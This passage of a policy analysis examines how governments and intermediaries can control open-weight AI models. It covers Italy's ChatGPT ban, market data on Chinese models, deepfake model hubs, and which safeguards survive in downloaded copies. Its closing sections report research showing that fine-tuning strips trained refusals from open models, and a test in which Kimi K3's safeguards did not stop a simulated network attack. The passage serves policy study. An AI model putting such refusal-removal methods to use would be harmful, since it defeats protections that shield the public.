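Losing ChatGPT had no significant effect on how much Italian developers produced overall, though they closed fewer issues. Developers with newer accounts, whom the study treats as less experienced, became slightly more productive. They were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two working days of the ban, but the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, although it may instead have distracted them. After a correction for testing many outcomes at once, only the rise in newer users' accepted code changes remained clearly significant.

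*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the study, made the more dramatic claim that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two days. The figure came from a sample of about 8,000 people and covered only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Broader measures of output showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces this version.

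In both versions, the economists also looked for signs that Italians were getting round the ban. On the first working day, a 100-point index of Google searches about VPNs was 52 points higher than predicted from the pattern in other EU countries. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. The economists also counted users of Tor, a network that hides a person's location. The number of Italians who entered it through "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9% that week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. *Beyond Code* (2025), which also used a ChatGPT ban to measure effects on software development, found that VPN searches rose during the ban and returned to normal afterwards.

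Searches measure interest in evading the ban more than success at it, and few people use Tor, so we can't tell from these figures how many Italians kept using ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies prohibit VPNs and Tor on their networks, which would confine most evasion to private devices. If they are right, the ban worked better on businesses than on individuals, as the encryption controls had, but they had no data on who evaded it. The small effect on output is also weak evidence about broader bans, because developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's models.

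ChatGPT is a closed service, so Italians using a VPN still had to reach OpenAI's computers. Someone who had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 would have no reason to search for a VPN, so data on VPN searches would miss continued use of the weights. The economists' method would suit South Korea's ten-week suspension of DeepSeek's app, with Japan or Taiwan for comparison, but app data would also miss use of the downloaded weights.

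### Downloads and derivative models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek's models for Chinese Communist Party narratives and also counted downloads. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rise in downloads of DeepSeek's models since January at more than 1,000%, while other accounts put it slightly below that. Both figures amount to roughly elevenfold growth. NIST credits the release of R1 with driving the adoption of Chinese models generally.

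The growth came while a dozen data protection authorities were questioning DeepSeek. None of them had restricted the weights, so the growth doesn't show that people defied them. The percentage is large partly because few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek before R1.

DeepSeek is now one of several popular Chinese developers on Hugging Face. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads there between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. Alibaba's Qwen models are far ahead of any American rival. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Hugging Face's August figures for the previous six months: more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million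 for Meta's.

National shares depend on how Hugging Face treats models without a clear nationality. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads over four years to models from individuals or from groups with no clear geographic base. In the more recent figures, Chinese and American models together make up 77.5%, leaving 22.5% for all others. Either the share of models without a clear nationality has fallen sharply, or the newer percentages exclude some of them.

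Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Automated systems may download the same file every time a server starts, and an inference host can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report, attributes 99.2% of downloads to 1.5% of the site's model repositories. About 86% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in total.

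Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for only 1%. Many of the small models probably took too little computation to train for the European Commission to treat them as general-purpose models. Download totals therefore mostly reflect models that the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models may not cover, and they barely reflect the largest models, whose developers are most likely to owe the extra duties for systemic risk.

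Derivative models are somewhat better evidence of use, because each one took some work to make. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 2.6 times the number derived from all of Meta's models, with 180 to 210 more appearing every day. Alibaba's team claims more than 300,000, so the count evidently depends on what qualifies as a derivative. Many derivatives are only compressed or converted copies, which take far less effort than retraining.

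*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) reduces the noise by focusing on about 1,500 leading language models and combining download counts with data on derivative models, performance and use through inference hosts. It finds that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead.

Sorting models by the uploader's country would understate that lead. According to 腾讯科技's summary, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published between January and July 2026 were adapted from Chinese models. Some were fine-tuned, and others were only compressed, converted or adjusted for particular chips. An American company that downloads one of these from an American publisher may be running Chinese weights without thinking of them as Chinese.

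### What American companies buy

In the largest survey figure, Chinese models received 89% of the surveyed American companies' spending on open models, as 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports. Moonshot's Kimi led with 61%, followed by DeepSeek with 15% and Z.ai's GLM with 11%. Meta's Llama, the most popular Western open model, had 7%. The polling company Morning Consult ran the survey in September 2026 for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. It questioned 400 decision-makers, who together controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending.

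That 89% is a share of a fairly small amount of money. Open models' share of usage rose from 11% to 19% in a year, and the growth rates Menlo gives imply that it measured usage in tokens, not dollars. Open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average, and closed ones about $0.70. For every 100 million tokens, companies would therefore pay $2.47 for open models (19 × $0.13) and $56.70 for closed ones (81 × $0.70). On these averages, about 4% of the money goes to open models, and about 3.7% to Chinese open models.

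Much of the 89% may go to American inference hosts that run the models, although the headline of the 观察者网 article describes it as paid to Chinese AI. Menlo gives the example of Cursor, an American maker of coding software, which built on a Chinese open model and used the American host Fireworks to run it during further training. An American regulator would have authority over both companies, whatever it could do about Moonshot.

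Spending records show slower growth. Among the corporate card issuer Ramp's customers that spent money on AI, 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). These platforms also serve American open models, so the share using Chinese ones could be lower. *More US firms turn to China's DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek topped Ramp's list of "trending" suppliers in June, but a small supplier can top such a list if it is growing quickly.

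Developers who choose among many models use Chinese ones much more heavily. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to whichever model a customer selects. 吕 (2026) reports in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* that Chinese models processed more tokens there than American ones in the week ending 1 November 2026, for the 27th week in a row. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June at Vercel, which hosts web applications.

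OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which helps explain why Chinese models do so much better there than in Menlo's survey. Software agents generate 80% of the site's tokens, so a few customers running large automated jobs can also shift the totals. Use of open or closed models can also grow without reducing use of the other kind. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates from OpenRouter data that use of both surged after R1, though open models gained market share.

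Individual cases attract more attention than these surveys but are much weaker evidence. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to save money, and that Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, moved many of his daily tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its release. Krikorian's choice shows that a well-informed buyer found the model good enough, but it is little evidence of how many companies would approve it for their staff.

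Copies that companies run themselves could be missing from all of these spending figures. A bank that runs Qwen on its own servers pays for chips, electricity and engineers, but buys no tokens and has no account with a host. American proposals to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models would reveal some of this use.

Self-hosting still requires skills that many companies lack. Menlo found that only 10% of AI developers trained models further in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those relied on an outside partner. Many large companies also prefer closed models. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 of the world's 2,000 largest public companies by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*,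 more than a third of the companies surveyed preferred closed models, and that preference was growing. The survey appeared in January, half a year before Kimi K3, so opinions may have changed.

The Menlo and Ramp figures describe American buyers and can't substitute for European data. A French bank is subject to the GDPR and the AI Act, and its customers may object to different things.

### Did regulation hold DeepSeek back in the West?

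DeepSeek's chatbot was much less popular in the West than in several countries with poor access to American services. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and describes its adoption in North America and Europe as low. Western governments had also been the most active in restricting DeepSeek, but these figures alone don't show that the restrictions caused the difference.

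The estimates are rough. Microsoft measures AI use from anonymised data about its own products, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access, but it does not explain in the report how it calculated DeepSeek's share. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek and has invested in OpenAI. A high share does not necessarily mean many users where overall AI use is low, as it was in Belarus and Cuba. The estimates probably also miss most use of the weights, since companies can run R1 inside their own products without sending anyone to DeepSeek's app.

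Many of the Western restrictions were too weak to stop the public from using DeepSeek. Its chatbot stayed available in Italy and Germany despite regulators' efforts. The United States had no outright ban on Chinese models in July 2026, yet DeepSeek's share there was also low. The orders and warnings may have discouraged people without blocking them, particularly at work. Microsoft banned its own employees from using DeepSeek, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Companies can impose such bans for security reasons even if no law requires them.

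Microsoft attributes the pattern to price, access and competition. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and does not require a credit card, which matters more in poorer countries. Its use in Africa was an estimated two to four times higher than in other regions, partly because Huawei and other partners promoted it. ClickOrlando adds that DeepSeek often did well where it was the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones. Few people used it in Israel and South Korea, where they already had alternatives they liked.

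Restrictions on DeepSeek's American rivals seem to matter in the countries where it did best. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Russia and Iran among the countries where ChatGPT was unavailable. A hosted service that is absent for years leaves its competitors far more room than one that disappears for a month, as ChatGPT did in Italy. But the free price and the preinstalled apps also favor DeepSeek in these countries, and Microsoft's figures can't separate their effects from that of the missing rivals.

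South Korea provides the strongest support for the claim that regulation held DeepSeek back. The app was second only to ChatGPT there before its suspension, but Microsoft found minimal use by the end of the year. The suspension could have slowed DeepSeek's early growth, but interest in a new app often fades even without a suspension. ChatGPT was also growing quickly. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the share of working-age Koreans who used AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026. Microsoft attributes much of the earlier growth to OpenAI's improvements in Korean.

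The claim has almost no support for published weights, because the orders against DeepSeek did not cover them. Korean developers moved towards Chinese models while Korean consumers largely ignored DeepSeek's app. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), another Global Times article, reports on a study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were based on Chinese models, up from 22% in 2025, and 35.9% were based on American models.

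Qwen accounted for 46.8% of the total, nearly all of the Chinese share, which left about 2.5% for DeepSeek and all other Chinese developers combined. DeepSeek's weights were also free to download, so its share among Korean developers was probably small because they preferred to build on other models. Alibaba offers Qwen in many sizes, including ones small enough to retrain cheaply, whereas the full version of DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters.

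## App stores, model hubs, payment firms and cloud hosts as points of control

South Korean developers who build on Alibaba's Qwen models can get the weights from Hugging Face, a company with staff, investors and offices in New York and Paris. A regulator that has no power over Alibaba can still send Hugging Face an order. It can also send orders to the app stores, payment firms and cloud companies that help a model reach its users, though each controls something different.

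### App stores and the "nudify" apps

App stores control which apps people can easily install and update on their phones. Article 9 of the DSA sets out how an EU country's courts and authorities can order a platform to act against specific illegal content, but the power to issue the order has to come from another law. Berlin's notices to Apple and Google about DeepSeek were not orders of this kind. In 2024, the US Congress passed a law that would fine app stores for distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Apple and Google removed TikTok in January 2025 and restored it in February, after the government assured them it would not enforce the law.

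Stores also remove apps under their own rules, as they have with "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Apple said it had removed 28, then restored two after their developers submitted changed versions. Google suspended several.

Many similar tools are not distributed through app stores. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) examined 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities and found links to 54 commercial nudify services. Such services typically run on a website or as a bot in the messaging app Telegram. When one bot stopped working in October 2025, a user recalled that another had come back after earlier takedowns, and someone else posted a link to an alternative.

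If an app store removes a nudify app that runs on an open-weight image model, the developer can still use the same weights in a website or a renamed app. Store removals mainly make such tools harder to find for people who would not look beyond the store.

### Model hubs and the leaked LLaMA

A model hub can delete its own copy of a model. American copyright law protects a host from damages over its users' uploads only if the host removes infringing material promptly after a valid notice. The EU's Digital Services Act gives hosts similar protection for all kinds of illegal content, unless they know about the content and fail to act. Neither law requires a hub to check every upload in advance.

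A model that can produce illegal images may itself be legal. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law enacted in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to let victims request removal. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the Act covers people who post such images and platforms that host them, but not people who supply the models or teach others to use them.

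In 2023, Meta used copyright to try to contain a leak of LLaMA, its first widely used family of language models. It had offered the weights to approved researchers on 24 February under a non-commercial licence. A week later, a user of the forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package, which let people download pieces of it from one another instead of from a central host. Other users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

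On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a program for downloading its LLaMA model. GitHub applied the notice to the project and all its copies, 403 repositories in total. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights. But people could share the weights over BitTorrent without using either company. On 6 June the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) still referred to the model's "unrestrained availability" in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg.

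In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and, with some conditions, use commercially. Few people then had a reason to look for the older, leaked model, so the leak doesn't show how long people would have kept using a forbidden one.

### Payment pressure on Civitai

Payment firms can cut off a model hub's income. They usually do this under their own contracts, which let them drop customers whose business they consider too risky. Governments can also compel them to do it. Sanctions law forbids them to deal with listed people and companies, and under Britain's Online Safety Act the regulator Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms to stop serving a website that breaks the Act.

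The largest known removal of published weights took place at Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, after pressure from payment firms. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models there that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", meaning they were made to depict a particular person. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a large image model to a new subject. Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its pages, but its rules did not clearly ban models that could produce them.

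In May 2025 Civitai lost its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would stop taking card payments on 23 May, and that users could not start memberships or buy the site's currency after that. On 22 May Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocuous ones. It called the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners".

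Civitai also mentioned new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act three days before the announcement, but the Act did not require Civitai to delete models, let alone harmless ones. Payment firms therefore got Civitai to do more within a week than the new law required.

Payment processors put similar pressure on Tensor.Art, a competitor to which many Civitai users had moved their models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that in July the site "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities because of the processors. Payment pressure works only on hubs that need the money, though. A site run by volunteers has little income to lose, and Hugging Face's revenue comes from a much broader business.

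The model hub Civitai responded to British regulation by leaving the market. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites a record showing that the site blocked visitors from the United Kingdom on 25 July 2025. British users lost easy access to the hub, but not to copies of its models stored elsewhere.

### Where the deleted models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and its users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they copied models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A separate website listed which file was which. The reporter found more than 5,000 of the deleted models this way, about a tenth of the total. This is a minimum, because he counted only the copies he could trace.

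Hugging Face had previously played a small part in this trade. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake models there in December 2024, though they searched only for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name and left out little-used ones. The removal at Civitai thus seems to have moved part of the trade to Hugging Face, a larger company with a better reputation.

Researchers and reporters disagree about whether Hugging Face's rules allowed the copies. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented" and conclude that all the models of identifiable people probably broke it. 404 Media found a rule against sexual content made without consent, but nothing that explicitly forbade such models. Hugging Face may have changed the wording between the two reviews, or the researchers and 404 Media may disagree about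 whether a model counts as content about the person it can depict. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions.

Hugging Face removed some models, but slowly. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites reporting that some models that broke its rules stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests. After a later investigation, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that some or all of the offending users' files were gone, but most of the users apparently still had accounts.

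Two studies give an idea of how many models remain available after a hub deletes them. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 image models made for purposes that at least one big hub bans or restricts. Many would be legal in most countries, since the total includes models for drawing nudes or copyrighted characters. Of the 8,318 found through one archive site, 997 (12%) were still available after Civitai had removed them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) followed links that 4chan users had posted while exchanging fake nudes. Of the models shared there through an archive, 63% had disappeared from their original hub at least once and could still be downloaded.

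The two percentages differ mainly because the studies drew different samples. Wang and colleagues searched the hubs for many kinds of rule-breaking models, while Cui and colleagues looked at what people shared in a community devoted to the worst use of such models. Hubs delete that material most often, and its users have the strongest reason to preserve it.

The archive relies heavily on Hugging Face for storage. Wang and colleagues traced the files for 2,099 of the archived models to 942 repositories belonging to 424 accounts. Four in five of those repositories had no description or an empty one, which makes them hard for moderators to notice. But a hub can compute a fingerprint of every file and block exact copies of those it has already banned, even if they have been renamed. Uploaders could evade this by altering the file slightly. Still, because so few accounts held the files, Hugging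 Face could probably remove much of the archive's stock if it wanted to or had to.

Hugging Face's responses to governments are less well documented. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that the company had deleted models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice but kept similar ones of the American president. To explain one deletion, a co-founder cited a ban on "political purposes" in the terms of the underlying software. The case shows that the company applied its rules inconsistently. Hugging Face had confirmed weeks earlier that China was blocking its website, but there is no evidence that Beijing requested the deletions.

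### Cloud hosts and the size of a model

Inference hosts, which run models on their own machines, have to comply with sanctions, and in November 2026 the United States extended its chip rules to some remote computing. Hosts also respond to bad publicity. In late 2023, OctoML was generating images for Civitai on Amazon's servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* says OctoML added a filter after reporters revealed that its executives knew some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography".

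Without such pressure, hosts may offer whatever the hubs contain. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the rule-breaking models in their study at two hosts, Runware and SogniAI, with all but two at Runware. A single order to Runware could end paid access to thousands of models there, but customers with a suitable graphics card could download many of them and run them at home.

Whether users need a host depends largely on the model's size. The memory needed to hold a model, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, and compressing them to 4 bits usually reduces quality only a little. At 4 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters needs (7 × 10⁹ × 4) ÷ 8 = 3.5 × 10⁹ bytes, or 3.5 GB. The table applies the same calculation to larger models and to accelerators (data-centre chips) with 80 GB of memory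 each.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Accelerators needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | None, since it fits on a laptop |
| Medium model | 70 billion | 35 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 5 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 18 |

These figures are minimums, because a working system also needs memory for the text it is processing and enough speed to answer in reasonable time. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for Kimi K3. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, 64 would cost $1.6 million for the chips alone. Renting them at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour would cost $160 an hour, which many companies could afford, but the owner of the chips could then identify the customer and end the contract.

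Kimi K3 is also the kind of open model that governments worry about most. British and American government testers had it attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. For now, hosts therefore have the most control over the open models with the most dangerous abilities.

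Hosts have much less control over image models. Cui and colleagues report that SDXL, a popular image generator, requires 8 GB of graphics memory, while Alibaba's video generator Wan2.1 requires 24 GB. They think the larger requirement helps explain why 66% of the fake nudes they collected were images and only 34% were videos. But Wan models produced two-thirds of those videos, so people used them despite needing an expensive graphics card. A guide that circulated on the forum claimed to cut the time to make one video on consumer hardware from 50 minutes to five.

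### How long large models will need a data centre

Compression alone will not make Kimi K3 small enough to run on a laptop. The model would still take up 700 GB at 2 bits per weight, which requires nine accelerators, or 350 GB at 1 bit, which requires five. Quality also tends to fall sharply when a model is compressed this much.

Consumer graphics cards are catching up slowly. Even if the memory of a good card doubled every two years from today's 24 GB, a generous assumption, a single card would take almost 12 years to reach 1.4 TB. But Apple has sold desktop computers with 512 GB of memory available to the graphics processor, and three of them linked together would have just enough to hold the compressed weights. They would run the model slowly, but a patient individual or a small criminal group might accept that.

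Smaller successors are likely to weaken the hosts' position sooner. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which alone would have halved the cost over those 23 months (0.7^1.92 ≈ 0.5). The remaining fall of about 140-fold must have come from other causes, such as equally capable smaller models, better software and price competition.

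A regulator may therefore be able to confine Kimi K3 to identifiable computers for years, but not all of its capabilities. If a later model matches it with a fiftieth of the parameters, that model will have 56 billion, and its weights will take up 28 GB at 4 bits each. The trend for GPT-3.5 may not carry over to skills such as hacking, which could depend more on size. But a rule that relies on hosts will probably become less effective as smaller models improve, and regulators would have to consider each new small model separately.

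### Could anyone enforce a ban on weights?

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the United States should review open models for safety and ban those that fail. He opposes a general ban on open models but thinks a ban on dangerous ones would work, because people get weights from hubs such as Hugging Face or run them on clouds such as Amazon's, and American law can reach both. Some people would still find the banned models, but the ban would make them as unattractive to ordinary companies as other goods on the dark web.

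The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. The leak of LLaMA supports his basic claim. Meta owned the model, objected within weeks and had GitHub's cooperation, but it still could not recover the copies. "Minutes" is somewhat exaggerated for the largest models, since downloading 1.4 TB takes about three hours at one gigabit per second and more than a day at a tenth of that speed, but a delay of a day hardly matters.

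Peng's argument is weaker on who would use the copies. Much of a safety rule's purpose is to stop law-abiding companies, since they serve most of the public. The encryption controls also worked mainly on people who did not look for a way around them. Copies do little harm if their owners can't run them, and for a model the size of Kimi K3, the number of copies matters less than the number of people with access to dozens of accelerators.

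Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that pools cryptocurrency deposits to hide who paid whom, is a useful comparison because nobody could change or delete its core code. In August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from using it. GitHub took down the source code, and companies that connected users to the program blocked access. Chainalysis, a firm that tracks cryptocurrency, found that deposits fell by 68% in the next 30 days. But the program kept running, and deposits reached about $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024, about 50% more than in all of 2023, according to the data firm Flipside Crypto. Rising cryptocurrency prices explain some of that growth. The recovery began well before a federal appeals court ruled against the sanctions in November 2024 and the Treasury lifted them in March 2025. A ban on model weights might reduce use by less than the initial fall in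 deposits suggests, because a mixing service hides its users less well when fewer people use it, while a downloaded model works just as well for one person.

Gomes makes a different objection, that restrictions drive people to less visible places. He expects demand to move to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware unless governments also offer supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored clouds. What happened after Civitai's removals partly supports this. Copies moved from pages that named the person depicted to unlabelled files, and some exchanges moved to torrents and private chat groups. Medeiros and colleagues also recorded a brief rise in 4chan posts about models and related tools in July and August 2025, which they call possible displacement. The rise came two months after the removals, so something else may have caused it.

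The trade also seems to have shrunk when it moved. The guides that Medeiros and colleagues found on the forum linked to torrents with 156 LoRAs of 141 women, compared with more than 34,000 "Celebrity" models on Civitai before the ban. The forum is only part of the underground market, and the archive sites offer far more, but users did complain about a shortage. One wrote in July 2025 that people now had to make new models privately and that he could not find any models of two particular women. Many of the guides had also disappeared by the time the researchers submitted their study.

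*Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that further action is worthwhile even when copies of harmful models are already in circulation. It says that hubs largely determine how easily people can get these models, and that this affects how many people misuse them even if the most determined always succeed. The record at Civitai fits that argument, but for some uses a large fall in the number of users may not be enough. A fake nude of a private person does serious harm even if only a few people can still make one, and the same would apply with far greater force to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

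A ban on Chinese open models would also be harder to justify to businesses than the removal of deepfake models was. Few companies openly defended models of celebrities, but American companies spend most of their open-model budgets on Chinese models and would lose money if they had to switch. They would probably comply, because they have auditors, insurers and contracts with American hosts. But they would have a strong reason to lobby for exemptions, as the software industry did over encryption.

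Foreign hosts are the largest gap in MacCarthy's plan, as he acknowledges. An American who loses access to Kimi K3 through Amazon could use Moonshot's own service or another host abroad. Gomes cites a count of 101 cloud regions with GPUs, of which 49 were in China and the United States combined and 52 were elsewhere. American companies run many of the foreign regions and would have to follow US rules there too, but Chinese companies would not. A ban could still forbid American firms from buying from such hosts, and their payments would leave records, but a private user with a foreign account and a few dollars of credit would be much harder to detect.

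Some foreign hosts may also have chips they were never supposed to get. Gomes reports that US prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the same assumed price of $25,000 each, that would be 6,400 chips, enough for 100 installations of the size Moonshot recommends.

MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, which already works with American police against child abuse networks and online scams. Unlike Washington, Beijing has authority over Moonshot, Alibaba and the Chinese clouds, so it could stop a dangerous model before anyone published the weights. He also suggests that the United States would have more to bargain with if every model, open or closed, had to pass a safety review before entering the American market. But Moonshot would have reason to submit its models only if it valued its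 American customers, many of whom now pay American hosts instead of Moonshot.

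## Which legal conditions survive in a downloaded copy

MacCarthy's proposed safety review would happen before release, so any conditions it sets that are meant to last must still work in a file the developer no longer controls.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists the safeguards that stop working once users have the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) covers similar ground from a perspective closer to a developer's, since three of its contributors work at Z.ai. The table applies the findings of both papers to nine common legal requirements.

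| Requirement | What becomes of it in a downloaded copy | Who can still meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The results describe the original file, not altered versions | The developer, before release |
| Documentation | It stays accurate for the original file | The developer, and anyone who alters the model, for their own changes |
| Filtering of training data | The gap in knowledge remains until someone fills it | The developer, before training |
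| Trained refusals | They remain until someone removes or weakens them | The developer at first, then whoever runs the model |
| Watermarking of outputs | Users can usually switch it off or strip it out | Whoever runs the model |
| Monitoring of use | The developer sees nothing | Whoever runs the model |
| Incident response | The developer can investigate and warn, but not intervene | Whoever runs the model |
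| Updates | They reach only the users who install them | The developer and the user together |
| Recall | Existing copies keep working | Each holder of a copy |

A developer can replace a faulty model only on computers it controls. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. It could publish a corrected version, but every company running the old one would have to choose to replace it.

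A developer can still learn a little about misuse indirectly. Tse and colleagues suggest watching the altered versions people post publicly and studying abuse of similar hosted models. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice recognises that monitoring is hard after release and encourages open-weight developers to use earlier safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the firms that build on the model.

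Watermarks are hidden signals that mark text or images as AI-generated. Many systems add the signal during generation, using software that anyone running the model can switch off. Developers can also train a signal into the weights, which is harder to remove, but further training or editing can strip it out. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) therefore argues that watermarking duties belong with the application rather than the model. A company that sells an image service can keep the watermark on, and an inspector can check that it does. A signal in the weights may still help an authority work out which model a product came from.

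### Testing what others could make of the model

Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a model can pass a safety test and then be altered into versions that would fail it. Developers can partly address this by altering the model themselves before release and testing the result.

According to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI delayed the 2025 release of gpt-oss and tested the model by training it to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions. It published the weights after concluding that they posed no greater danger than existing models. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. A law could require them and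 an inspector could repeat them, but a good result can go out of date as people find better ways to alter the model.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to apply stricter danger thresholds to open-weight models than to hosted ones, because nothing outside the model will catch what its own safeguards miss. They recommend releasing risky models in stages and cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example. Selected security partners tested it first, wider hosted access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Some of this account comes from Z.ai itself. Still, a staged release gives a regulator time to act while the developer can still correct or withdraw the model.

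### Trained refusals

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers searched for the version of each attack that weakened refusals most without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. They rated the modified models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. Every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggested that size offered no protection.

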